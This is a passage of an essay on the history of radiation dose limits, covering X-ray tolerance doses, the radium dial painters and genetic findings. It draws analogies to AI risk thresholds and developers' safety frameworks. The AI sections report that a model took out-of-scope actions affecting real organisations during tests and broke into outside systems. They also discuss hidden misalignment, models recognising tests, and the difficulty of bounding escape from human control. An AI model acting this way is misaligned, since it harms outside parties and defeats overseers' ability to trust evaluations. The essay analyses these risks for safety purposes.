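The American limit of 0.1 r was measured in air and the international limit of 0.2 r on the skin, so the two were closer than they look. If backscatter adds 50%, 0.1 r in air is 0.15 r on the skin, which is three quarters of the international limit. The handbook committee called the remaining difference irrelevant.

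AI thresholds have the same weakness if they fix a score without fixing the tools and time the model gets. Two developers could then use the same score for different levels of ability.

### How much twenty healthy workers prove

Suppose Mutscheller had examined 20 people and found all of them well. If each had a chance *p* of injury, the chance of finding none injured would be (1 − *p*)²⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 14%. So 20 healthy workers would rule out an injury rate above about 14% at the usual 95% confidence level, but not a rate of 10%.

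If none of the people examined were harmed, the upper bound on the injury rate is roughly three divided by the number examined. Lowering that bound to 1% takes about 300 unharmed people, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000. Barclay and Cox's single case excludes almost nothing, because even if that dose injured 19 people in 20, they could have examined the one who was unharmed. A survey of current staff may also miss people who fell ill and left.

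These bounds apply only to injuries that would have appeared by the time of the examination. For cancer, the length of the follow-up matters more than the number of people. If 20 workers each received the full 1934 limit for ten years, each would have a dose of about 5 Sv. At the ICRP's 1990 figure of 4% per sievert, that adds a 20% chance of a fatal cancer, so about four of them would eventually die of cancer caused by the radiation. The real figure was probably lower, because the X-rays of the time deposited much of their dose near the surface of the body and many staff received less than the limit. But a doctor who examined all 20 after six years might well have found nothing wrong, and would have learned little more by examining 2,000 people after six years, if the tumours took twenty years to appear.

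When the American committee adopted 0.1 r a day, it believed that the figure included a large safety factor. In 1954, 18 years after the limit came in, the committee reported that no harm had appeared among people who had kept within it, but acknowledged that they had not been at work long enough for anyone to be sure that a lifetime of such exposure was safe. Physicians later found extra cancers among radiologists, many of whom had started work before there was any limit.

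Wintz set his limit at a tenth of the dose he thought safe, to guard against burns and blood damage. If cancer risk is proportional to dose, that margin would also have prevented nine in ten of the cancers the higher dose would have caused, though he was not looking for cancer.

### What a clean record shows about an AI model

AI developers reason in a similar way when they argue from past models to the next one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that the current models are very unlikely to have severe, undiscovered misalignment, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend. Anthropic bases this claim partly on its experience with earlier models, and partly on evidence about how it trained the current ones and how they behaved in tests. The report also says this reasoning could fail if models' abilities and tendencies change suddenly as the models grow, or if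 models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

METR reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low. This was their best guess, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would have revealed a higher risk. Their review was fairly light. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have blocked publication, though it removed nothing.

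A radiologist may be healthy because the body can tolerate the dose or because the dose has so far been tiny. Raising the dose would be safe only in the first case. Mutscheller's limit at least kept new workers at about the same dose as earlier ones. But if current AI models have caused no catastrophe mainly because they lack the ability, their record gives little reason to trust a more capable successor.

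The record does include lesser harms. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs of British government tests, its model Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people or organisations. The testers had switched off the model's cybersecurity safeguards, so 21% is not the rate in ordinary use. But a short trial can easily mislead. If the true rate was 21% and the testers had stopped after five runs, they would have had a 31% chance of seeing no such actions.

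Developers can collect far larger samples than any radiologist could. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had broken into outside systems. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found the three cases that the company disclosed in July. That scan had overlooked a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access, and when Anthropic scanned those in August, it found a fourth case, from January. The company then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The wider search found the same four cases and nothing else as serious.

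The transcripts are not independent trials and the search can miss incidents, so the rule of three cannot be used to put the rate of further incidents below one in 160 million. All four incidents occurred in tests built by the same outside partner, where a faulty configuration connected Claude to the internet. A million runs in well-sealed environments reveal almost nothing about what the model would do in a badly sealed one, so the number of different situations matters more than the number of transcripts, and nobody has a good count of those situations. The first scan also shows that a search can miss an incident the company has on file.

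Protections can be missing even when no harm is seen. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary published the day after the report, notes that Anthropic had found an eleven-month gap in the automated filters (classifiers) that guard against help with known chemical and biological weapons. The company had not noticed the gap earlier, and it revised its past assessment of that risk for the worse.

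A clean deployment record therefore puts an upper limit only on the estimate of how often a particular model, with its existing safeguards and in the ways people have actually used it, causes harm that the developer can detect. It is useful evidence about frequent, visible problems, just as healthy staff were useful evidence about burns, but it is weak evidence about a rare attack or a model that behaves well until it has an unusual opportunity. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and that the risk is hard to bound with confidence even for the coming months.

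### Safety margins in AI frameworks

Developers cannot divide a capability by ten, because a description such as "significantly help" has no scale. They build margins in other ways, as Google does with its alert thresholds. Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, used computing power as the scale. The company would test a model each time its effective compute (training computation adjusted for better algorithms) had grown fourfold. It aimed to design the tests to trigger a warning while effective compute was still at least six times below the dangerous level. A model that narrowly avoided the warning at one test would then still be below the dangerous level at the next.

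Wintz did much the same, but his scale was more closely linked to the harm. An operator's dose falls in proportion to the roentgens received. A model's ability does not fall in proportion to its training compute, so a model trained with a sixth of the compute may be nearly as dangerous or not dangerous at all. The sixfold gap was a sensible precaution, but nobody had evidence that it was large enough.

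A safety margin also protects only if the developer can tell when a model has crossed the warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) deals with models that could take over AI research and so speed up progress. METR, which had much greater access for this review than in October, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Both can be true, because the margin is meant to let a developer cross that threshold while the danger is still some way off. Anthropic had also revised its threshold for automated research since its previous report, which makes the assessments harder to compare.

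To know how much margin is left, a developer needs tests that the model cannot yet pass. In June, before the release of Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 did so well that the tasks could not establish an upper limit on its ability, and METR said it would need more hard tasks to find one. Drawing on other evidence as well, METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. By August, according to the commentary on the risk report, Anthropic's own best task-based tests had also reached their ceiling. A photographic plate that has gone completely black has the same defect, because it shows that a lot of radiation reached it but not how much.

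Developers then rely on judgement, which outside reviewers have not always accepted. Anthropic's February report rated the catastrophic risk from automated research as very low. In a May review, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion.

The margin also depends on how often a developer assesses its models. Under its current policy, Anthropic assesses each model at release and publishes a risk report every three to six months (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). An X-ray room stayed about as dangerous between inspections unless someone changed the tube or damaged the shielding, but a developer's models improve between reports. A margin that was wide enough in one report may therefore be gone before the next. The warning level has to allow for the fastest progress the developer thinks plausible between reports, plus the time it needs to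 put safeguards in place.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research suits this better than most because part of it is a rate, namely a doubling of the pace of AI progress. A developer could set an alert at a much smaller speed-up, say 20%, and publish its estimate of the current speed-up each quarter. Working out how much of a speed-up is due to AI would take judgement, and the choice of 20% would be as much a guess as Wintz's factor of ten. But outsiders could see how close the company was to its limit and whether the margin was shrinking.

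## The radium dial painters and the 1941 limit on radium in the body

Mutscheller and Wintz could estimate the doses healthy staff received, but they had no measured doses for the people X-rays had injured. The committee that set the first limit on radium inside the body, in 1941, had measurements of both healthy and sick people. There were only 27 measurements, but from them the committee could see roughly where illness began and set its limit well below that level.

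### Lip-pointing and "radium jaw"

In luminous paint, alpha particles from a very small amount of radium made zinc sulfide glow. Coursey (2022), in *The National Bureau of Standards and the Radium Dial Painters*, gives the proportion at a factory in Orange, New Jersey, as about a milligram of radium to 30 or 40 grams of zinc sulfide. At its busiest, the factory, which became the US Radium Corporation, employed as many as 250 young women to paint watch and instrument dials. Some were only 15. They drew the brush between their lips to keep a fine point on it, swallowing a little paint each time.

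Frederick Flinn, a professor of industrial hygiene whom the company had hired, estimated how much paint the women swallowed. He collected a week's worth of cloths from a factory where painters used them to point their brushes, and concluded that a painter who used her lips could swallow half a gram of paint a day. Rowland (1994), in Argonne National Laboratory's *Radium in Humans*, converts this to 13 to 17 micrograms of radium, or 2.5 micrograms if the paint was weaker. Later experiments with volunteers showed that about a fifth of the radium in such paint passes from the gut into the blood, so even with the weaker paint a woman could absorb half a microgram a day.

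The body treats radium much like calcium, its chemical relative. It excretes most of what it absorbs and stores the rest in bone. Some paint also contained mesothorium, a shorter-lived form of radium that settles in bone in the same way.

In 1924 Theodor Blum, a dentist, described a dial painter with a severe bone infection of the jaw, which he called "radium jaw". Harrison Martland, the county medical examiner, began his own investigation the next year. In June 1925 he autopsied Edwin Leman, the company's chemist, and found radium in several organs. Days later he tested Sarah Maillefer, a seriously ill dial painter, and found that she was radioactive too. She died that week. Martland's first major paper on radium poisoning described three people with radium in their bodies, of whom one was dead, one had dying bone and a blood disease, and one was still healthy.

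In 1926 Flinn published the opposite conclusion, that dial painting posed no industrial hazard. He changed his mind over the next two years, after a painter in Connecticut broke her thigh bone without falling and turned out to have about 100 micrograms of radium in her body. By 1931 Martland had counted five bone cancers among 18 dead workers from the Orange plant, too many to be explained by chance because bone cancer is so rare.

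### Measuring radium in a living person

Radium decays into radon, a gas. The body exhales some of the radon, and the rest decays inside it into products that give off gamma rays, which pass out through the flesh. Martland looked for the exhaled radon and the gamma rays with electroscopes, in which a charged strip of gold leaf sinks faster when radiation ionises the air around it. He held one 18 inches above Maillefer's chest and used another to test her breath.

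These early tests could detect radium but gave only a rough idea of the amount, and a tester could easily miss the radium. In April 1928, when five dial painters were suing the company, Flinn examined them with the electroscope two or three feet away and a table partly in between, and found no radium. Coursey suggests that Flinn knew how the distance would affect the reading. Elizabeth Hughes, a physicist working for the women's lawyer, had already found that the breath of all five made the electroscope's leaf sink at least twice as fast as normal. In November, the physicist Gioacchino Failla tested the women with the company's own scientists and declared all five radioactive.

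Robley Evans, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made the measurement accurate in the 1930s. His patients lay curved in an arc, so that every part of the body was about a metre from the detector. He used the gamma rays to calculate how much radon was decaying inside the patient, then added the radon in the breath to get the total. One woman who had stopped painting dials in 1929 still had 9.7 micrograms of radium in her body seven years later.

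### How the committee reached 0.1 microgram

By 1940 Evans and his colleagues had reliable measurements of the radium in 27 people's bodies. Seven people had 0.5 microgram or less and no symptoms. The other 20 had between 1.2 and 23 micrograms, and all had symptoms.

The armed forces wanted luminous dials for the coming war, and the industry was taking on many new painters. A Navy representative pressed the National Bureau of Standards to produce safety rules. The Bureau assembled a nine-member committee that included Evans, Martland, Failla, Flinn and a representative from each of two radium companies. A few years earlier, another researcher had suggested limits of 10 micrograms or 1 microgram. The new measurements showed that 10 micrograms was well inside the range of injury and 1 microgram was only just below it.

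The data could not determine which limit below 0.5 microgram the committee should choose. According to Coursey, the members looked for an amount they would be perfectly comfortable for their own wives and daughters to carry, and agreed on 0.1 microgram. They left this reasoning out of the published handbook. The choice was a judgement about acceptable risk, but the measurements had already narrowed the range, and the members' test made them think about the risk as if their own families would bear it.

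The limit of 0.1 microgram was a fifth of the highest burden without symptoms and a twelfth of the lowest burden with them. It also had a second, larger margin, because the 27 people had carried radium for many years, in most cases about two decades, and had excreted most of what they first absorbed. By one later estimate, the starting burden was about 20 times the one Evans measured, so someone with 0.5 microgram in 1940 might have begun with 10. A new painter had to stop work on reaching 0.1, a hundredth of that. Rowland puts the extra margin at a factor of 10 to 100.

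That margin mattered because seven healthy people are weak evidence. By the method used above for Mutscheller's staff, finding no symptoms in seven people rules out only injury rates above about 35%. The 20 sick people provided much more evidence. Many radium patients came to the researchers because they were ill, so the series exaggerated how often radium caused disease. But a search that starts with sick people should also find those who fell ill from small amounts, if there were many of them, and Evans had found none.

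The National Bureau of Standards' *Safe Handling of Radioactive Luminous Compound* (1941) set out how to apply the limit. Employers had to test the breath of every applicant and repeat the test regularly. The limit of 0.1 microgram of radium in the body corresponded to a millionth of a microcurie of radon in each litre of breath. (A microcurie is the radioactivity of one microgram of radium.) Anyone who reached that level had to change jobs at once. Painters could not point a brush with their lips or fingers, and the adhesive had to taste unpleasant.

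The committee also warned that its limits might not be safe in combination. Painters risked swallowing paint, and they also breathed radon and received gamma rays from the paint around them. Each limit was based on people exposed to only one of these hazards, and nobody knew how far the three together might lower the safe level. The committee therefore advised employers to keep exposures well below all three limits.

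### How the limit fared

Rowland reports that, up to the early 1990s, nobody who entered the industry after 1925 had developed a cancer that researchers attributed to radium. The main reason was the ban on lip-pointing, which had largely taken hold by 1927, long before the 1941 limit. The ban reduced the amount of radium that painters absorbed far more than any later rule did. The early painters, whom researchers at Argonne and elsewhere traced and measured for decades, provided a better test of the limit.

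By the end of 1990 the records covered 2,383 people whose radium had been measured. Of these, 64 had developed bone cancer and 32 had developed cancers of the sinuses or of the air spaces behind the ear, including five who also had bone cancer. Radon collects in these cavities and irradiates their lining. The 1941 committee did not know about the head cancers, which doctors first reported in radium patients in 1952, but its limit was low enough to guard against them too.

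Researchers compared these people by intake, meaning the radium that had originally entered the blood, which is much larger than the burden left in the body years later. The lowest intake followed by bone cancer was equivalent to about 100 microcuries. The woman with that intake had started painting in 1918 and was diagnosed in 1981, 63 years later. None of the 2,101 people with lower intakes had bone cancer.

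Another measure is the dose to the skeleton in grays (Gy), where one gray is 100 rad. Thomas (1994), in *Tumorigenesis in the U.S. radium luminizers*, found neither kind of cancer among 1,391 female dial workers with average skeletal doses below 10 Gy. But Rowland's list includes a dial painter with a head cancer and a dose of 8.6 Gy, though that figure leaves out mesothorium, which may have taken her above 10 Gy. The list also includes a man who drank radium water every day as a small boy and developed a head cancer after a calculated dose of 1.9 Gy. Rowland thinks this figure underestimates his dose, because growing bone sheds radium quickly and the later measurement would have missed the radium already lost.

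"No cancers" here refers only to these two kinds. In one group of dial painters, 26 women died of breast cancer, while the researchers had expected 16 such deaths. The deaths did not rise with the estimated whole-body dose of gamma rays, and nobody has established the cause of the excess.

The programme ended in 1993, when more than 1,000 of the measured people were still alive. *Radium Dial Workers* (Martinez, Jokisch and colleagues, 2021) describes a new study that is tracing deaths among 3,276 dial workers up to 2019.

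### Did the dial painters prove a threshold?

Evans argued that bone and head cancers did not occur below about 10 Gy. He suggested that this was because tumours took longer to appear when the body held less radium, and with small enough amounts the delay exceeded a human lifetime.

In November 1969 two scientists from the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in California told a US Senate subcommittee that his data showed nothing of the kind. Gofman and Tamplin (1969), in *Studies of Radium-Exposed Humans*, combined Evans's series with a similar one from Argonne and asked how many cancers to expect at low burdens if risk were simply proportional to the radium left in the body:

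- Of 81 people with 1 to 10 microcuries, 28 had cancer. With a typical burden of 5.5, that is a risk of about 6.3% per microcurie.
- The two series had 182 people with 0.01 to 0.1 microcurie, typically 0.055.
- The expected number of cancers among them was 182 × 0.063 × 0.055 = 0.63.

No cancers appeared, but with 0.63 expected, the chance of seeing none was about 53% (Gofman and Tamplin used a cruder method that gave 37%). The absence of cancers was therefore what a straight line with no threshold would predict. It was even weaker evidence about the limit itself. If people lose 95% of their radium over the decades, a worker who starts with 0.1 microcurie ends up with 0.005. At around that level, the two series had 97 people and an expected 0.03 cancers.

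Their tables also list six people who had developed cancer with less than 1 microcurie of radium in their bodies. The lowest burden among them was 0.45 microcurie, slightly less than the highest burden that had seemed harmless in 1941. The comparison is inexact because these people had had longer to excrete their radium. Still, if the 1941 committee had set the limit at 0.5 because nobody at that level was ill, the limit would have had little or no safety margin.

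Evans replied in 1974, measuring exposure by the dose to the skeleton instead of the radium remaining in the body. He found no tumours among the 503 people who had received less than 10 Gy, and 19 among the 67 who had received more. He also tested the straight-line relation between dose and tumours that Gofman and Tamplin had published in 1971. If it were right, the chance of so poor a fit to the data was less than one in 200 million. An analysis by Goss in 1970 was less decisive. His straight line predicted 3.4 tumours among 406 people with low doses, but there were none. If the line were right, the chance of finding none was about 3%. Goss could have rejected the line by the usual 5% standard, but he did not think the evidence was strong enough.

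Both sides had a point because they tested different claims. Gofman and Tamplin showed that the data from people with low burdens could not by themselves rule out a straight line, while Evans showed that a straight line fitted the whole range badly. A curve that starts almost flat and then climbs steeply fits both results. In his last analysis, Rowland found that the risk of bone cancer rose roughly as the intake to the power 3.15, so a tenth of the intake carried about a 1,400th of the risk. A threshold at 79 microcuries fitted as well. *Bone sarcoma in humans induced by radium* (1996), which used corrected doses, favoured a threshold. But Rowland found no support for Evans's idea that tumours take longer to appear at lower intakes.

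The data on the 1,391 women are therefore good evidence that a straight-line model exaggerates the risk of bone cancer from small amounts of radium. They cannot show that the risk is zero, and they provide little evidence about X-rays or other cancers.

### From radium to plutonium and strontium

The atomic bomb project produced plutonium, which also lodges in bone and gives off alpha particles. Bomb tests later spread strontium-90, another radioactive substance that bone absorbs. Nobody had a series of people whom either substance had poisoned. Evans proposed to use radium as a fixed point and to carry its limit over by means of animals. Experimenters would give some dogs radium and others plutonium, and compare how much of each caused the same disease. The assumption was:

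toxicity of plutonium in people ÷ toxicity of radium in people = toxicity of plutonium in dogs ÷ toxicity of radium in dogs

Three of the four quantities can be measured, and the equation gives the fourth. For example, if 1 microcurie of plutonium made dogs as ill as 5 microcuries of radium, the human limit for plutonium would be a fifth of the 0.1 microcurie limit for radium, or 0.02 microcurie.

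Using the ratio is much safer than applying an animal dose directly to people. In 1944 Evans and his colleagues found that rats needed about 150 times as much radium as people, relative to body weight, to develop the same chronic symptoms. A human limit taken directly from rats would have been dangerously high. But if rats are equally resistant to plutonium, the factor of 150 cancels out of the ratio.

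The method fails if a species is unusually sensitive to one of the two substances. Any mistake in the radium limit also carries over to every limit derived from it, which is why Gofman and Tamplin wanted the authorities to stop using radium in this way. There was almost no human data to check the method independently. Doctors had injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium in 1945 and 1946, but only four were still alive when Argonne traced them in the 1970s. Argonne found no sign of harm in the survivors and did not tell them they carried plutonium.

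### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

AI developers also compare a new hazard with a more familiar one. They estimate a model's marginal risk, which is the danger it adds to that from the tools people already have, rather than its total danger. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) shows how this can work for cyberattacks. The analyst breaks an attack into steps, estimates each from historical rates and expert opinion as if language models did not exist, and then estimates the steps again assuming the attacker has a model's help.

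This resembles Evans's method. The number of past attacks by people is the fixed point, and an uplift study gives the ratio. If criminals carried out 100 successful attacks of some kind each year and the model doubled what an attacker could do, one would expect about 100 more. The ratio would have to be the same for real criminals as for the volunteers in the study, just as Evans needed it to be the same for people as for dogs. The method suits OpenAI's High level, where a model amplifies existing routes to harm, but not the Critical level, where a model opens a new route and there is no past record to multiply.

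The result depends on the baseline. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found that developers compare their models with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model, or competitors' models. Microsoft's framework takes into account currently available tools, including models whose weights anyone can download. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises this for making Microsoft's assessment depend on how much risk other companies tolerate.

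Comparing a model with its rivals, as Google does, makes sense for a single release, but the risk can compound if every developer does this for every release. Suppose each new model may raise the yearly chance of a disaster by 10% over the chance with existing models. After ten models that each add the full 10%, the chance is about 2.6 times what it was, although no developer has broken the rule. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of this exponential growth. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (a different paper from the OECD's account of the same title), warn that if companies allow for the models they expect from competitors, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to do so.

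The radium limit did not have this weakness, because it applied to the total in a painter's bones, regardless of which employer's paint it came from. An employer could not hire someone who already had more than 0.1 microgram. If the rule had instead let each employer add 0.1 microgram to what a painter already had, she could have carried 1.2 micrograms after twelve jobs, the lowest burden at which Evans had found illness, without any employer breaking the rule.

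European transport regulators use existing systems as a baseline and require a new system to be at least as safe as the old one. Risk can therefore stay level or fall, whereas it could climb under a rule that permits a small increase each time.

A baseline can also move without anyone deciding to relax it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends the most intensive checks for downloadable models that surpass the best closed ones, and lighter checks for those well behind. This directs effort to the models that add the most risk. But as closed models improve, a downloadable model whose abilities stay the same drops into the lighter category without becoming less dangerous.

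Koessler and colleagues recommend stating the permitted increase in absolute terms, which is an improvement. They point out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. But small absolute increases also add up. To limit the total, developers would have to measure against a fixed baseline, such as the tools available at the end of 2021, and count the contributions of all models together. This gets harder every year because fewer people work without AI and the defences against attack change. Still, developers could use a rough estimate against a fixed baseline to detect a growing total, which they would miss if they only compared each model with last month's, however precisely.

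### What AI developers have not measured

Evans could rank 27 people by the amount of radium in their bodies and see who was ill. AI developers have scores for many models, but no comparable series in which models below some score proved harmless in use and models above it caused a catastrophe. They can use the long record of cyberattacks carried out without AI as a baseline for that risk, but they have no such baseline for a model that escapes human control. Ziosi and colleagues list the lack of historical data among the obstacles to estimating the risk of losing control.

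Developers could begin a series of cases with lesser harms. After an incident such as the break-ins of 2026, they could publish the model's scores, the tools it had and the safeguards in place, along with the same details for similar runs that ended harmlessly. Comparing them would show which conditions distinguish the harmful runs from the harmless ones, but it would not establish the threshold for a catastrophe. The results would also be harder to interpret than Evans's, because the harm from a model depends on who is using it and for what, while a microgram of radium in the bones has much the same effect however it got there.

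## Animal experiments, genetics and the end of the safe dose, 1927 to 1966

The radium committee of 1941 had measurements of sick people, but the X-ray committees had data only on healthy staff whom nobody had followed for long. After the Second World War, the X-ray committees therefore relied more on laboratory animals, and they cut the limits partly because of the results. They also changed what a limit meant, because geneticists had found a kind of damage that seemed to have no safe dose.

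Experimenters had been irradiating animals for decades by then, with little effect on medical practice. *The Genesis of the Linear No-Threshold Hypothesis* (Klos and Rentetzi, 2026) describes work from 1903 to 1907 on frogs, newts and chicken eggs, and on pregnant rabbits, cats and guinea pigs. The embryos grew poorly, developed malformations or died. When Karl Försterling presented such results to a congress in 1907, a foreign guest anxiously asked whether doctors had seen the same in children. Doctors still kept X-raying pregnant women, and in 1924 the Swedish radiologist Lars Edling recommended X-rays for diagnosing pregnancy, after about 270 such examinations. The ICRP made no specific recommendations for pregnant women until 1965. The early experimenters had no agreed unit of dose, so a doctor could always assume that a diagnostic exposure was too small to matter.

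### Muller's fruit flies

In 1927 Hermann Muller, a geneticist in Texas, found a way to count the mutations that X-rays cause. Because most mutations are invisible, he bred fruit flies so that a new lethal mutation would leave a bottle with no males.

A female fly has two X chromosomes and a male has one. Muller used females with one X chromosome that carried both a gene for narrow eyes and a gene that killed any male that inherited it. He X-rayed ordinary males and mated them with these females. Each narrow-eyed daughter inherited the narrow-eye chromosome from her mother and an irradiated one from her father, and passed one or the other to each of her sons. The sons that inherited the narrow-eye chromosome died. Those that inherited the irradiated one lived unless the X-rays had caused a lethal mutation in it, in which case the daughter had no living sons. Muller could therefore detect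 these mutations by counting the bottles without males.

Muller found about 150 times as many mutations in heavily dosed flies as in untreated ones. In 1930 his student Clarence Oliver reported that lethal mutations increased in proportion to the dose. Later experiments suggested that a dose had the same effect whether the flies received it in minutes or over weeks.

Skin, by contrast, recovers between doses. In its 1954 handbook, the National Bureau of Standards gives 700 r as the dose that slightly reddens skin in an hour. If a doctor splits the treatment into two sessions a day apart, each has to be 535 r to have the same effect, and if the treatment is spread over a month, the total has to reach about 1,900 r. Wintz had counted on this recovery when he judged what dose was safe. But if mutations never heal, a worker's genetic damage depends on the total dose since the first day of work,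 however slowly it builds up.

When Muller received the Nobel Prize in 1946, Klos and Rentetzi report, he told his audience that there was "no escape from the conclusion that there is no threshold dose". He had good evidence that mutations rose in proportion to dose over the range he and his colleagues had tested. But much of that evidence came from doses of hundreds or thousands of roentgens, while X-ray staff were receiving a tenth of a roentgen a day.

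### Why small effects need thousands of mice

The atomic bomb project, which limited its workers to 0.1 r a day, paid for long experiments on how such exposures affected mammals. At the National Cancer Institute, Egon Lorenz exposed mice and guinea pigs to gamma rays for eight hours a day, at rates from 0.11 r to 8.8 r a day. Guinea pigs at the higher rates died early with failing blood production. Mice at the lowest rate lived at least as long as unexposed mice.

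Lorenz's mice might seem to show that 0.1 r a day was safe, but lifespans vary so much that a small loss is hard to see. Suppose mice live 700 days on average, with a standard deviation of 175 days. An experimenter who wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, at the usual 5% standard, then needs roughly these numbers:

| Loss of lifespan | Mice needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 10% (70 days) | 100 |
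| 5% (35 days) | 400 |
| 1% (7 days) | 10,000 |

The number of mice needed rises with the square of the precision required. If the loss of lifespan is proportional to dose, detecting the loss at a tenth of the dose takes a hundred times as many mice.

The American subcommittee on external radiation, whose report the National Bureau of Standards published, acknowledged that establishing small differences would take thousands of animals rather than dozens, and that experimenters had used too few. They had therefore measured the loss of lifespan at high doses and extrapolated to lower ones. This method implied an appreciable loss in mice and rats at about 0.1 r a day. The subcommittee said that nobody could yet decide whether the extrapolation was justified, and that there were no figures for people. Lorenz's result did not settle the matter either, because a loss of one or two per cent could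 easily have gone undetected in groups of a few hundred mice.

Applying the results to people raised further problems. X-rays that pass through a mouse lose much of their strength before reaching the middle of a man's body, so the same exposure does less harm to his internal organs. Mouse results therefore overestimate that harm, which is an error on the safe side. But the comparison between two kinds of radiation also depended on which injury the experimenter counted. Fast neutrons were four or five times as effective as X-rays at killing mice, and more effective still at causing cataracts, which developed in most of the neutron-exposed mice before they died but in few of the X-rayed ones. Evans's plan to derive a plutonium limit from the radium limit, using a ratio from dogs, has the same weakness, because a ratio that holds for one disease may not hold for another.

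### The subcommittee's decisions of 1948

The American protection committee set up the subcommittee in December 1946 under Gioacchino Failla, who had found the five dial painters radioactive in 1928. Its members included Muller and the geneticist Curt Stern. The subcommittee made its main decisions in Chicago in June 1948, but its report did not appear until September 1954, as the National Bureau of Standards' Handbook 59, after people had already been using its numbers for years.

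| What the limit covers | Limit on X-rays |
|---|---|
| Blood-forming organs, ovaries and testes, lens of the eye | 0.3 r a week |
| Skin, when the whole body is exposed | 0.6 r a week |
| Hands or feet alone | 1.5 r a week |
| People over 45 | twice the limit for younger adults |

The old limit of 0.1 r a day allowed 0.55 r over a working week of five and a half days. The subcommittee calculated that the blood-forming organs, which lie about five centimetres deep on average, had been receiving at least that much because radiation scatters inside the body. The new limit of 0.3 r a week therefore cut the permitted dose by about half.

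The subcommittee chose the blood-forming organs as the critical tissue, meaning the one that sets the limit, because radiologists seemed to die of leukaemia more often than other doctors did. The National Bureau of Standards handbook says there were too few cases for reliable statistics, but animal experiments pointed the same way. Skin cancer was usually curable, whereas leukaemia was always fatal, so the subcommittee could have set a much higher limit for the skin. It set one only twice as high because it wanted to prevent both diseases. The limit for the hands was higher still, at 1.5 r a week, because an adult's hands contain hardly any blood-forming tissue. That is about 75 r a year, close to what Mutscheller proposed for the whole body in 1925.

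The subcommittee had no direct evidence that 0.1 r a day was too high. Radiologists generally believed that it did no harm, and some had received more. The subcommittee cut the limit because the animal experiments suggested a smaller safety factor than people had assumed, and because nobody had followed workers for long enough. New machines also produced more penetrating rays, which delivered a larger dose to the internal organs, and a growing share of the population was being exposed.

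Muller's discovery influenced the subcommittee's wording more than its dose limit. The subcommittee reasoned that if any dose can cause mutations, then strictly speaking no dose is a "tolerance dose", so it preferred "permissible dose". But it did not think inherited damage required a lower limit for workers, because the effect on later generations depends on the total number of harmful genes in the population, and even large doses to a few thousand people would make little difference to that total.

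The subcommittee still reasoned about leukaemia much as Wintz had. It supposed that leukaemia might follow permanent damage to the blood-forming organs, as skin cancer followed permanent damage to the skin, and concluded that doses should stay below the level that causes such damage. The handbook therefore treats mutations as having no safe dose and leukaemia as probably having one. It also advises keeping all exposure as low as practicable, which is sensible whether or not a safe dose exists.

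### From Chalk River to five rem a year

Failla took the numbers to England in September 1948, and the British committee informally agreed to compatible values. A year later, representatives of the United States, Britain and Canada met at Chalk River, the Canadian atomic research centre, and accepted the main recommendations. They raised the weight given to alpha particles from 10 times that of X-rays to 20 times. The ICRP adopted the essentials in London in 1950. The 0.3 r a week from Chicago became the international standard four years before the full reasoning was published. The agreement of three countries and the ICRP added little evidence that the number was right, because they had all started from the same proposal.

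In the 1950s, hydrogen bomb tests spread radioactive fallout around the world, which undercut the argument that only a few people were exposed. William Russell, a geneticist at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, found that the mouse genes he tested mutated about 15 times as readily as fruit-fly genes at the same dose. In June 1956, the US National Academy of Sciences and the British Medical Research Council published reports on radiation hazards on the same day. The Academy's genetics committee, which included Muller, recommended that the average person's reproductive organs receive no more than 10 r from man-made sources by age 30, when people had had about half their children. It also recommended that no individual receive more than 50 r by that age.

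The existing limit for workers was incompatible with this. At 0.3 r a week for 50 weeks a year, someone who started at 18 could receive 180 r by the age of 30. In 1958 the ICRP replaced the weekly limit with a formula for the total dose a worker could have accumulated by a given age:

D = 5 × (N − 18)

D is the dose in rem and N is the worker's age. At age 30 the formula gives 60 rem, close to the geneticists' 50. The ICRP also allowed no more than 3 rem in any 13 weeks. A worker with a low past total could therefore receive up to 12 rem in one year, but the average over a working life could not exceed 5 rem a year.

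Under a weekly limit, last month's dose did not affect how much a worker could receive this week. Employers now had to keep a running total of each worker's dose, which is the relevant measure if damage adds up.

The genetic argument for the new rule soon weakened. In 1958 Russell and his colleagues reported that mice given a dose slowly had only about a third as many mutations as mice given it quickly. Some genetic damage in mammals evidently did heal, or failed to become permanent. The 1958 rule probably helped mainly by preventing cancers, although the geneticists had worried more about workers' descendants.

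### The linear model and a worked example

Applying Muller's straight line to cancer took a further step, because a mutation passed to a child starts in an egg or sperm cell, whereas cancer starts in some other cell of the body and may need several changes. In 1957 Edward Lewis, another fruit-fly geneticist, compared leukaemia among atomic bomb survivors, radiologists and two groups of patients who had received X-ray treatment. He estimated one or two extra cases a year for every million people exposed to one rad, and argued that a straight line with no threshold fitted the figures.

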